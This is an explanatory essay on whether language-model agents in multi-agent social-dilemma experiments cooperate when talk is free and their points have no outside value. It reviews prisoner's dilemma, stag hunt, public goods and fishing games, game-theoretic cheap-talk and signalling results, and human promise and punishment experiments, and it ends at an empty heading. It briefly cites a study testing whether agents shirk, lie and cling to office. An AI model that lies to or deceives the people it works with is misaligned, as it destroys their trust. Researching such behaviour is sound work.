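# Cooperation among language-model agents that can talk but have nothing at stake

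## What it means for AI agents to have nothing at stake

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Its output depends on that text and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A language-model agent is a language model that another program runs in a loop. That program sends the model a description of a situation, extracts an action from the reply, works out what the action changes, and sends an updated description with some record of what has happened so far.

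Researchers now put several of these agents into one environment, let them write to each other, and watch whether they cooperate. Some want to use the agents as stand-ins for human subjects, which *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) describes as increasingly common. Others expect agents to work side by side in real organisations, and *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives this as its reason for testing whether agents shirk, lie and cling to office. The problem of cooperation is much older than the technology. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines problems of cooperation as cases in which agents have opportunities to improve their joint welfare but cannot easily take them. People in that position argue, promise, vote, make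 rules and punish, and language-model agents readily produce the talk that accompanies these activities. But the agents' points have no use outside the game, and an agent that finishes with zero has lost nothing else that anyone can identify.

### A round seen from the inside

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) describes a four-player game and prints its prompts in full. Each prompt opens with a player number and a goal: "Your sole objective is to maximize your personal score." It then gives the rules, the points for each outcome, and the history of earlier rounds. In the message stage, each model must choose a single word to broadcast to the group. The prompt labels this word non-binding "cheap talk", the economists' term for messages that are free to send and commit nobody. The program collects the four words and pastes them into a further prompt.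 Each model then reasons in writing and names its action in a fixed format that the program can read. The program scores the four actions, adds the results to the history, and starts the next round.

These templates describe the history as past words and actions, so a model would have to work out its own running score from the rules.

Other experiments fill the same slots differently. Bin Tareaf's standard set-up shows agents a table of past play and a memory of five rounds. The seven agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also see five rounds of their own history, plus anonymised data on everyone else, but cannot send messages. Seyedin and colleagues give each agent the whole game so far, including private messages addressed to it. In the fishing simulation in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the players have names and occupations. After each month's catch,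 a "Mayor" reads out who took what, the fishers chat, and each model gets a separate prompt to write down anything it needs to remember from the conversation. Later prompts include these notes as the character's memories.

The goal varies too. Madmoun and Lahlou instruct the agent to maximise its score. Piatti and colleagues give each fisher the aim of a good income over many months. *Corrupted by Reasoning* deliberately leaves out any goal, and the template in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) forbids the model to refer to the scenario as a game. So when an agent seems to want points, the experimenters have often told it to pursue them. The "players" in a group are also often the same model, which the program calls four or five times under different names.

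### The games

Four games recur throughout this research.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Madmoun and Lahlou use the same points as Bin Tareaf. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. A social dilemma is any situation like this, where each does better by not cooperating but all do better if everyone cooperates.

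The stag hunt looks similar but has a different logic. In Madmoun and Lahlou's version, four players choose between stag and hare. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone hunts hare, the stag escapes, and the stag hunters get 0 while each hare hunter gets 3. A player who is sure the other three will hunt the stag has no reason to hunt hare, since 10 beats 3. Cooperation can still fail if the players doubt one another, but a non-binding message might remove that doubt.

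The public goods game is a social dilemma for a group. Each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides privately how many to pay into a common pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally, so every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, the payer included. A player who contributes *c* tokens therefore ends the round with (20 − *c*) + 0.4 × (everyone's contributions added together). If players give all or nothing, the results are these:

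| Players who pay in all 20 | Pot after multiplication | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 128 | 32 | – |
| Three | 96 | 24 | 44 |
| Two | 64 | 16 | 36 |
| One | 32 | 8 | 28 |
| None | 0 | – | 20 |

Each player ends with 32 tokens if all four contribute and 20 if none do. A single free rider, who contributes nothing but still shares the pot, gets 44, while the three contributors get 24 each. Whatever the others do, a contributor who switches to contributing nothing gains 12 tokens, because 20 tokens in the pot return only 8 to the person who put them there. Each of the other three players loses 8 tokens as a result.

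In a common-pool game, players take from a shared stock instead of paying into one, and what they leave behind regrows. In the version by Piatti and colleagues, the stock is a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, five fishers each choose a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the remaining fish then double, up to the limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. If each fisher takes 10 tons, the remaining 50 double back to 100, so the group can keep fishing at that rate for all twelve months and take 120 tons each. If everyone takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and no one gets any more. If one fisher takes 30 tons while the others take 10, the lake drops to 30 tons and recovers only to 60, which lowers the sustainable catch from 10 tons each to 6. The fisher who took more keeps all of the extra 20 tons, while the smaller stock reduces what all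 five can catch later.

### A scale of stakes

The stakes for an agent can range from no payoff at all, through a stated payoff, a persistent consequence, and training on the outcomes, to effects on the real world. Points in a public goods game and fish in a simulated lake are both numbers in a computer, but the points are only a stated payoff, while catching too many fish leaves fewer for later rounds.

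Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, built three versions of one scenario that cover the lower part of this scale. In each version, four agents request materials from a shared store over eight periods. The simplest version is play with no payoff, because the prompt describes the store but does not mention what becomes of the materials. Another version adds a stated payoff. The materials go to the agent's region for the current period and do not carry over, so the benefit does not affect what the agent can do later. In the last version, each agent holds a reserve that starts at 50. The program adds each request to the reserve, subtracts an operating cost of 20 every period, and permanently removes an agent whose reserve reaches zero. An agent must request at least 13.75 units per period on average to last all eight periods. This version has a persistent consequence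 because the result of one choice limits the next.

Most published experiments use stated payoffs or persistent consequences. Experiments with stated payoffs are easy to run in bulk, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) records 826,990 decisions across 38 games. The usual public goods game also has stated payoffs, since every player gets a fresh 20 tokens each round whatever happened in the last one. Consequences persist in Piatti and colleagues' lake, where losses carry forward, and in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), where wealth does. In the latter, ten agents start with 10 tokens each and choose what share of their current holdings to put into a pot that the program triples and divides equally. After ten rounds, each agent holds 590,490 tokens if all ten put in everything every time, and still holds 10 if nobody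 contributes.

The line between stated and persistent stakes is a little blurred. Even when players get fresh tokens every round, the history carries over, and players who see that someone cheated may stop cooperating with the cheat. That can hurt the cheat, but only because other agents choose to respond, since the program itself doesn't change the cheat's options.

In all the experiments so far, the model's weights stay fixed during play. An agent that goes bankrupt in period seven has the same weights as in period one, with different text in its prompt, and the next episode starts from a clean prompt. Madmoun and Lahlou had another model write strategic lessons after each game and put them at the start of later prompts, which can look like learning but changes only what the agent reads. Training on the outcomes would change the weights. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language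 Models* (2025) does this in two-player social dilemmas with reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), the agents discuss and vote in a game of hidden roles, further training updates them on that experience, and they play again. The researchers used the win rate mainly as a measure and not as the main reward during training, so the agents were not shaped simply by winning and losing.

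Effects outside the simulation are at the far end of the scale. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) considers agents that bargain over heating, money and safety in buildings. Bad bargaining can leave a tenant in a cold flat. The tenant plainly has something at stake, but it is disputed whether a language model can have a real stake in the strict sense, meaning a result that matters to the one who chooses, beyond the game itself. A place further along the scale does not imply all the earlier ones, since an agent with fixed weights can still do real damage. An agent trained on thousands of outcomes may also never affect anything outside its simulation.

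### Rules in words and rules in code

Groups of people protect their cooperation with institutions, which, according to Dafoe and colleagues, range from informal norms to formal legal systems. For agents in a simulation, a more useful distinction is whether the environment enforces a rule.

Piatti and colleagues' fishers provide an example of a symbolic institution. After one of their chats, a fisher's memory records that the community agreed on a limit of 10 tons per person. The limit exists in that note and in whatever the others recall of the conversation. The next month, the prompt still lets every fisher choose any catch from 0 to 100 tons, and a fisher who takes 40 receives 40, though the others can complain afterwards.

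The manager in Seyedin and colleagues' study is an enforced institution. Five agents play a public goods game in which each token in the pot returns 0.32 tokens to every player, and one agent, the manager, sees how much each player contributed. The manager can spend up to ten punishment tokens a round, and for each one the program deducts three tokens from the target's payoff. A free rider gains 13.6 tokens by withholding all 20 of its tokens, but loses 15 if the manager spends five punishment tokens on it. The manager can therefore make free riding unprofitable, which complaining about a 40-ton catch cannot do. Punishment is weaker in the common-pool game of *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), where each token spent removes only two.

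A single design can mix the two kinds. In one game of *M3-BENCH* (2026), five players vote on a minimum contribution and on whether a punishment removes zero, one or two points. The environment applies the winning punishment rate. The minimum looks more like a symbolic rule, since players may still contribute anything from 0 to 10 and the benchmark counts how many comply. If the majority votes for a rate of zero, the punisher loses a point and the target loses nothing, so the punishment is only a rebuke. Threats can be ambiguous in the same way. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world whose agents leave lasting written texts, including a warning that unauthorised collaboration "will be met with destruction". Destruction is not one of the actions available in that world, but agents can take energy from a neighbour, so the threat's force depends on whether other agents choose to act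 on it.

Ghoroghi also distinguishes enforcement, which detects a violation and penalises it, from regimentation, which makes the violation impossible. A lake program that rejected any catch above 10 tons would be regimentation. It would work on any agent, even one that picked its numbers at random, whereas a fine might not.

### What a fine can do to an agent without interests

Sanctions, Ghoroghi writes, "bite only insofar as agents value what the institution controls". This difficulty runs through the whole subject. Seyedin and colleagues' fine changes the payoffs, and in that sense it is fully enforced. But the target starts the next round with 20 new tokens, and the 15 that it lost would have bought it nothing. For an agent with no interests a fine in points may be as symbolic as a rebuke. Both reach the model as a few more words or digits in a prompt. (Losing the manager's office is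 different, since a manager who loses an election also loses the power to punish.)

Better behavior after the fine doesn't show that the agent has something at stake either. Human writing contains many examples of people who behave better after a penalty or a scolding, and a model trained to continue such writing could reproduce either pattern without caring about anything. Downes and colleagues hold roughly this view, that language models predict social life but don't take part in it. They grant that a model with fixed weights could in principle pursue an objective that depends on the state of the game.

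Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, ask whether each agent pursues an objective, its own or its user's, even when that brings it into conflict with the other agents or the system as a whole. This test doesn't depend on whether the agent cares about anything. A trading agent that seeks profit for its owner would pass, and a fine would then count as a loss because it sets back that objective. According to the paper, most social simulations so far give agents few objectives of this kind.

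Experiments can test these views. If points work on an agent as an incentive, then doubling a fine that was too small to make free riding unprofitable should change its conduct, and rewording the announcement should not. If a fine works as a cue, the wording should affect the agent's conduct a good deal and the size of the fine should have little effect.

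## What game theory predicts for free and costly messages

Game theory assumes that players prefer more points to fewer and works out what each should do, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. For such players, the theory predicts fairly exactly when talk will matter. These predictions are useful even if language-model agents are nothing like such players, because behaviour that departs from them needs some other explanation.

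### When a free message carries information

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe a worker, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and a firm, Rayco, which must give her a demanding job or an undemanding one. Suppose Sally prefers the demanding job if her ability is high and the undemanding one if it is low. She gains nothing by lying, so Rayco can act on what she says. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability. She would claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

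Most situations lie somewhere between these two, and the standard model of them comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows a number, such as her own ability, and sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. In a common version, the receiver wants the action to match the number, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, the bias. Exact messages can't work, because the sender would add the bias to her number if the receiver took claims at face value, and would add it twice if the receiver subtracted it. Crawford and Sobel showed that vaguer messages can still convey information. In equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and reports only which interval contains hers.

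Suppose Sally's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, her bias is 10, and both sides want the action as close as possible to their own ideal. One equilibrium has two messages, "below 30" and "above 30", to which Rayco responds with 15 and 65, the midpoints of the two intervals. If Sally's ability is 20, she would like Rayco to act as if it were 30. Telling the truth gets her 15, which is 15 too low, and lying gets her 65, which is 35 too high, so she tells the truth. The dividing line is at 30 because a Sally with that ability would like 40, which is 25 away from both responses. A bias of 5 allows up to three intervals, while a bias of 25 or more allows only one, so the messages convey no information. How much information talk can convey therefore depends on how far the two sides' interests overlap. It can also depend on how long they talk. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long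 Cheap Talk*, proved that long conversations can achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has anything to reveal.

All these games have another equilibrium in which talk is useless. If Rayco ignores Sally, she may as well send random messages, and if her messages are random, Rayco is right to ignore them. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines this "babbling equilibrium" as one in which the message doesn't depend on what the sender knows and the response doesn't depend on the message. It exists even when the two sides want exactly the same thing. The theory also doesn't determine which words carry which meanings. Sally could say "low" when her ability is high and "high" when it is low, as long as Rayco understood her.

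Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd between people who share a language. They argue that such people start from the literal meaning of a remark and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. The theory alone doesn't imply that listeners do this, so Farrell and Rabin add it as an assumption. A language model has learned the usual meanings of words from human text, so it plausibly starts from the literal meaning too. It is less clear whether it then takes the speaker's motives into account.

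### Promises

Agents in group games mostly talk about what they are going to do. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such messages. A message is self-committing if the speaker does best by carrying it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then. "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests when the speaker mainly wants company at dinner.

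In a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 given earlier, a speaker who promises to cooperate has no incentive to keep the promise. If the partner believes it and cooperates, the speaker gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it. The promise also doesn't reveal what the speaker plans to do, because a speaker who plans to defect also wants to be believed. The partner's cooperation would raise the defector's score from 1 to 5. Even a listener who is certain that the speaker will cooperate scores more by defecting. The theory therefore predicts that promises will change nothing in a single round.

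The stag hunt is harder. The economist Robert Aumann raised an objection in 1990 with a two-player version, which Farrell and Rabin retell with hunters named Artemis and Calliope. Artemis's points come first in each cell:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis's message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by hunting stag and 8 by hunting rabbits. But Artemis would send the same message if she planned to hunt rabbits. She would then get 8 if Calliope hunted stag and 7 if Calliope hunted rabbits too, because they would compete for them. Whatever Artemis plans to do, she wants Calliope to hunt stag. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag conveys no information about what the players will do.

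Calliope also needs to be very confident that Artemis will hunt stag before she risks it herself. If she puts the probability at *p*, hunting stag gives her 9*p* points on average, and hunting rabbits gives her 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*. Hunting stag is better only if *p* is above 7/8.

Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but still suspect that talk would help the hunters coordinate a good deal. Charness (2000) tested the question with students in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* and cites a remark by Farrell that the order of decisions may matter. If Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits, she sends her message only to gain a point. If she chooses her message first and expects Calliope to believe it, her best choice afterwards is to hunt stag. Most programs ask a language-model agent for its message before its action, which is the order that favours cooperation. However, a model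 that reasons in writing before it sends the message could still choose its action first.

Aumann's objection depends on a hare hunter gaining one extra point when the other player hunts the stag. In Madmoun and Lahlou's four-player stag hunt, a hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do, so has no reason to mislead them. Hunting the stag is also much less risky there, since it gives more points on average once a player thinks there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will do the same. Talk can therefore work in that game even under strict game theory. If it does, that is not evidence against Aumann, and it gives little reason to expect agents to keep promises in a prisoner's dilemma.

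### Condemnation and fines

In the four-player public goods game, a player who contributes a token gets back 0.4 points and so loses 0.6, whatever the others do. Suppose the group votes that everyone must contribute all 20 tokens and that it will publicly condemn anyone who doesn't. If the program does nothing with this vote, the payoffs stay the same and the best reply is still to contribute nothing. This holds even if the vote is unanimous and the group repeats it every round.

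Suppose instead that the program fines anyone who withholds all 20 tokens. Withholding them saves 20 × 0.6 = 12 points, so contributing is better only if the fine is more than 12. When the other three players contribute everything, a contributor ends with 32 points, while a free rider ends with 34 after a fine of 10 and 30 after a fine of 14. The theory therefore predicts that a fine of 10 will deter no one, even though it takes points away.

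If the program catches only half of the free riders, a player who cares about average points will contribute only if the fine is above 24 points. A player can also avoid a fine for withholding all 20 tokens by contributing just one, which loses them 0.6 points. Full contribution is the best choice only if the fine exceeds 0.6 points for every token withheld.

Condemnation can have more effect when the same players meet again, because the others can respond to cheating. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate until one of them defects, after which both defect for good. The first to defect gains 2 points at once and then loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation is an equilibrium if the chance of another round is always at least 50%. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium. Words can therefore move the players from one equilibrium to the other, even though the rule itself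 is not binding.

Farrell and Rabin discuss a similar case, in which one of two competing firms proposes that both cut their output to keep prices up. The proposal is self-committing if the firms expect to compete for long enough. It isn't self-signalling, since each firm would like its rival to cut output whatever it plans to do itself. The proposal is no longer self-committing if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can later punish cheating in that round, so players who only want points will defect in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. The theory's prediction for an experiment with agents can therefore depend on whether the prompt states the number of rounds.

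### What makes a costly signal believable

When free messages fail, a player might prove sincerity with a costly one. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows when this works. In its example, some workers produce 1 unit and others 2, and the employer can't tell them apart when hiring. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, counting time and psychic costs as well as money. Education doesn't make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching *y*\* raises a worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers won't get that much education if *y*\* is above 1, and the more productive ones will if *y*\*/2 is below 1, so any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the workers correctly. More generally, the benefit of being believed must be greater than the cost to honest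 senders and less than the cost to dishonest ones.

A high price alone doesn't make a signal informative. If education cost all workers the same, Spence points out, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. In group games, a cheat can even gain more from being believed than an honest player does. Suppose three players in the public goods game will contribute everything if a fourth convinces them that he will contribute too, and nothing otherwise. If he fails to convince them, he can keep his 20 points. If he convinces them, he ends with 32 points by contributing, a gain of 12, or 44 by free riding, a gain of 24. An honest player would therefore pay up to 12 points to make a convincing promise, and a cheat would pay up to 24, so any fee high enough to deter cheats also deters honest players. To separate the two, the signal has to cost the cheat more, as a deposit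 does if the program returns it only to those who contribute.

Spence's condition fails when the players don't care about the cost of the signal. If education bothers both kinds of worker only a tenth as much as before, the threshold must lie between 10 and 20. At a hundredth, it must lie between 100 and 200. If education doesn't bother them at all, no threshold works, because both kinds will acquire any amount of it for the higher wage, and the signal becomes cheap talk. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, finds a similar limit for reports that are costly to falsify. As the cost of misreporting shrinks, his model comes arbitrarily close to one of pure cheap talk.

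These workers still want the wage. A worker who cares about neither the wage nor the cost has no reason to prefer one choice to another, so the theory predicts nothing. The same is true of an agent without interests, unless its instructions or training make it act as though points mattered. If it uses extra tokens to prove its good faith, the others learn something only if agents tend to avoid using extra tokens, and avoid it more when they intend to cheat.

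### How words alone could change behaviour

Talk can help players select among equilibria, as in the stag hunt, but only when a game has more than one. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has only one, so a theory in which talk helps in that game must add something to the payoffs. Even when there are multiple equilibria, the players may disagree about which they want. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. If both announce their own favourite at the same time, they still have no plan.

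Guilt at letting down a partner who kept a promise could make promises useful in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose this guilt takes away 3 points. A player who cheats a cooperating partner then gets 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 for mutual cooperation. Two defectors still get 1 each, so defecting is still the best reply to a defector. This turns the game into a kind of stag hunt, in which a promise can help. Farrell and Rabin mention empirical studies in which people playing for moderate stakes behave much as if this were so. In the public goods game, guilt would have to take away more than 12 points, the same threshold as for the fine, because it lowers a player's payoff in the same way.

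A cost of lying is slightly different because it comes from making a false statement, whether or not anyone relied on it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model. In the stag hunt, a tiny cost might be enough for players to coordinate on the stag. Charness notes that one existing model predicts this if a false message causes its sender even slight discomfort. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a tiny cost would affect what players say more than what they do. A player who plans to defect gains nothing from a promise that the listener will ignore, so he would rather keep quiet, but he would still defect.

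Condemnation would have some force against a free rider who values the group's good opinion. He will contribute if keeping that opinion is worth more than 12 points to him. A player who cares about esteem for its own sake would mind a rebuke even in the last round, unlike a player in a repeated game who protects his reputation only because other people's opinions affect how they will act.

### Agents without interests

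Equilibrium selection requires the least of an agent, which has to choose actions that score well under the rules in its prompt and treat messages as evidence of what the others will do. A model prompted to maximise its score might do both without caring about the result.

Guilt, lying costs and esteem all require a player who minds losing something, so they can't literally apply to an agent without interests, though they might still describe its behavior. Training could leave a model reluctant to break promises, and an economist could express that reluctance as a penalty of, say, 5 points. Such an agent would break a promise to gain 12 points but not to gain 2. If the size of the gain makes no difference, the 5-point penalty doesn't describe the agent's behavior.

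Evolutionary models don't assume that players want anything. In Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, simulated players follow fixed strategies, such as "send the cooperative signal, then cooperate only with those who also sent it", and tend to copy strategies that score better than their own. Points matter because they determine which strategies spread. When everyone can meet everyone, cooperation fails completely unless players sometimes switch strategies at random, and even then it barely rises. When players interact only with a few neighbours on a network, cooperation can survive because cooperators form clusters. Most experiments with language-model agents have no equivalent process, since the weights stay fixed and no agent copies a more successful neighbour's strategy.

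Imitating human text could lead an agent to keep its promises, just as it could lead the agent to behave better after a fine. A model that has just written "I will cooperate" may go on to cooperate because cooperation often follows such a statement in human text. If so, promises should raise cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and condemnation should raise it even without a fine. Explanations based on guilt and esteem make the same predictions, so such results can't show which explanation is right.

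Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, argue that theory and human experiments don't settle how messages will affect language-model agents, because a message may just anchor a model's choice or make it less random. They ran four small open-weight models through four repeated two-player games, with and without a one-sentence message before each round. In one of the games, Harmony, cooperating yields 5 against a cooperator and 3 against a defector, while defecting yields 1 and 0. Cooperating is best whatever the partner does, so a promise gives a player no useful information. Messages nevertheless raised the share of cooperative choices by roughly 18 to 23 percentage points in all four games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

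Incentives don't explain the result in Harmony, and guilt is an unlikely explanation because cooperating already gives the highest payoff. But without messages, two of the models mostly alternated between the two actions, even in Harmony, so some of the improvement must come from breaking that habit. A stronger model might play Harmony correctly from the start, leaving no room for messages to improve its play.

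Farrell and Rabin's "swordfish" suggests another test, in which agents use the word "swordfish" to mean "I will cooperate". Players who reason from the points lose nothing by using this code, provided everyone understands it. A model that cooperates because it imitates what usually follows a promise in human writing should cooperate less with the code, since people rarely use "swordfish" as a promise.

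## Human experiments on talk, votes, disapproval and costly signals

In a public goods game with no talk and no penalties, people usually contribute fairly generously at first and little or nothing by the end. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of 12 such experiments. In the early rounds, players contributed an average of 40% to 60% of what they had. In the last round, 73% of the 1,042 subjects contributed nothing, and many of the others contributed very little.

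Part of the reason is that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more. About half the subjects in a one-shot experiment were conditional cooperators, according to *Voting, Punishment, and Public Goods* (Kroll, Cherry and Shogren, 2007). A conditional cooperator who finds free riders in the group can respond only by contributing less. This also hurts the other cooperators, who then contribute less too.

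The human benchmark for agents is therefore a contribution rate that falls over the rounds. An agent that contributes half its tokens in the first round resembles an average person, but if it still contributes half in the tenth round, with no talk or penalties, it is contributing more than the average person would. The experiments below test what can stop the decline.

### Talk before the choice

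Talk has a large effect on cooperation. Sally (*Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, 1995) analysed 35 years of published prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that cooperation rose significantly when people could communicate. Predictions that assumed pure self-interest were usually poor. They were wrong even about the direction in which monetary stakes changed cooperation, and they could not account for influences such as the content of the instructions.

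*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results and found that average cooperation was 1.01 standard deviations higher with communication than without it (*d* = 1.01). The standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary. The effect was larger for face-to-face discussion (*d* = 1.21) than for written messages (*d* = 0.46). If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average with communication is higher than about 84% of the results without it, and the average with written messages is higher than about 68% of them. Communication helped more in larger groups, and it made no significant difference whether people talked only before a repeated game or during it as well.

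Language-model agents usually communicate in text, so the figure for written messages is the fairer benchmark. But it covers very different kinds of writing, and a player who may send only one fixed sentence can do less than a player in an open chat room. In an experiment by Bochet, Page and Putterman (2006), summarised by Kroll and colleagues, both chat-room and face-to-face communication raised cooperation more than the opportunity to punish did. Balliet's figures also come from comparing separate studies, which may differ in more than the form of communication.

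He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, separated three possible reasons why face-to-face talk increases cooperation. It may make people feel closer, let them make promises they don't want to break, or help them judge whether the other person is likely to cooperate. In their experiment, talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and they attributed roughly 74% of the increase to people judging each other. Someone who can recognise a cooperative partner can cooperate with that partner and defect against others. Text gives an agent fewer cues for judging a partner, and if all the players are the same model under different names, they may have few lasting differences to recognise.

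### Keeping a promise when breaking it pays

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, designed a game in which a selfish player would always break a promise. Player A chooses whether to enter a partnership with player B. If A stays out, each gets $5. If A goes in, B decides whether to roll a die. If B doesn't roll, B gets $14 and A gets nothing. If B rolls, B gets $10 and A gets $12, unless the die shows a one, in which case A gets nothing. Rolling costs B $4 and gives A $10 on average. If A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B refused to roll or rolled a one, which gives B some cover.

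If B cares only about money, B won't roll, so A will stay out if A expects this. A note from B before the game doesn't change the payoffs, and the pair play only once, so B can't gain later by earning A's trust now.

Charness and Dufwenberg ran the experiment with 230 pairs of people in 15 sessions at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Sessions lasted about an hour, and participants earned $16 on average, including $5 for showing up. In some sessions, B could write anything on a sheet of paper for A to read before choosing. In others, A could write to B, or neither could write. They also ran a version in which both players got $7 if A stayed out, which made the partnership less attractive to A.

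| If A stays out, each gets | Who could write | A went in | B rolled | Both did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Nobody | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 | B | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $5 | A | 67% | 39% | 26% |
| $7 | Nobody | 23% | 25% | 8% |
| $7 | B | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Letting B send a message made B 22 to 24 percentage points more likely to roll. Letting A send one had no significant effect, so contact between the players doesn't explain the increase by itself. Of the 48 Bs who stated an intention to roll, 38 (79%) did, compared with 14 of the 43 (33%) who wrote something else or nothing. Some Bs may have promised because they already planned to roll, so this gap may exaggerate the effect of a promise. But that can't explain why more Bs rolled overall when they could write.

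Charness and Dufwenberg explain the result by guilt at disappointing someone. In their model, B's guilt is proportional to the amount B thinks A expects to receive. Suppose B feels 50 cents' worth of guilt for every dollar of disappointment. If B thinks A is 90% sure of a roll, A expects $9, and not rolling causes $4.50 worth of guilt, which is more than the $4 B would gain. If B thinks A is only 50% sure, the guilt is worth $2.50 and B keeps the money. A promise can help by raising A's expectations, provided B knows they have risen.

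To test this, they asked the As how many Bs would roll, asked the Bs to guess the As' average answer, and paid $5 for accurate guesses. In the $5 game with messages from B, the Bs who rolled guessed 73% on average, while those who didn't guessed 45%. The same pattern appeared in all five versions of the game. It fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because people who have decided to roll might assume that others expected it.

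*Why Do People Keep Their Promises* (Vanberg, 2008) tested the explanation more directly and found that changes in expectations could not account for the effect of promises. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake. Telling an agent that its partner expects nothing should make it more likely to cheat if it keeps promises because of something like guilt aversion, but should make little difference if it has simply learned to do what it said it would do.

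Another possibility is that the Bs wanted to look good to the experimenter. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a double-blind repeat of the experiment, designed to rule out such influences. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from the original results, which suggests that people keep promises even when they expect no credit.

### Agreements, with and without fines

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) is the best-known experiment on talk and penalties together. Its title refers to Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are but words. The paper challenged the assumption that people can't commit themselves to resist a strong temptation unless an outside authority enforces the commitment. Subjects played a common-pool game in groups that stayed the same for an unknown number of rounds. In some versions they could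 talk face to face, in some they could pay to fine each other, and in some they could do both. Researchers have since re-created the experiment with language-model agents.

Talk raised cooperation without any fines. Kroll and colleagues report that fines increased cooperation only when combined with face-to-face talk. A group that hasn't agreed on a limit may not know which catches deserve a fine, so an agreement can make fines more useful. Fehr and Gächter point out that the players also had selfish reasons to cooperate and punish, because they would meet again and could remember who had done what.

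Fehr and Gächter removed most of these reasons. They ran the four-player public goods game described earlier. In half the rounds, players then saw what each of the others had paid in and could give each of them up to ten punishment points. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9, and ten cost 30.

A few punishment points are enough to make free riding unprofitable. If the other three players contribute everything, a free rider earns 44 tokens, compared with the 32 he would have earned by contributing everything too. Three points take away 30% of the 44, or 13.2 tokens, leaving him 30.8. If the other three players assign one point each, each pays only 1 token. But a purely selfish player wouldn't assign any points in the last round, or in any round with people he won't meet again.

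The 112 subjects were students from many fields other than economics, and they earned an average of $34 in about two hours. Some stayed in the same group of four for ten rounds, while the computer formed new groups for the others every round. Even in the fixed groups, the screen listed the other players' contributions in random order, so nobody could build a personal reputation.

Players chose to pay to punish others, and contributions rose steeply. In groups whose members changed, the average contribution over ten rounds was 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. In fixed groups, it was 7.5 without and 17.0 with. The difference was greatest at the end. In the last round with fixed groups, 82.5% of players contributed all 20 tokens when they could punish, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing when they couldn't. Players in fixed groups who contributed at least 14 tokens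 less than the others' average received an average of 6.8 punishment points, enough to take away more than two thirds of their earnings.

Fehr and Gächter avoided words like "punish" in their instructions and told players only that they could assign points. A free rider who received seven points still learned that the others disapproved, as well as losing money, so the experiment can't show whether the disapproval or the lost money mattered more.

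### Disapproval without a fine

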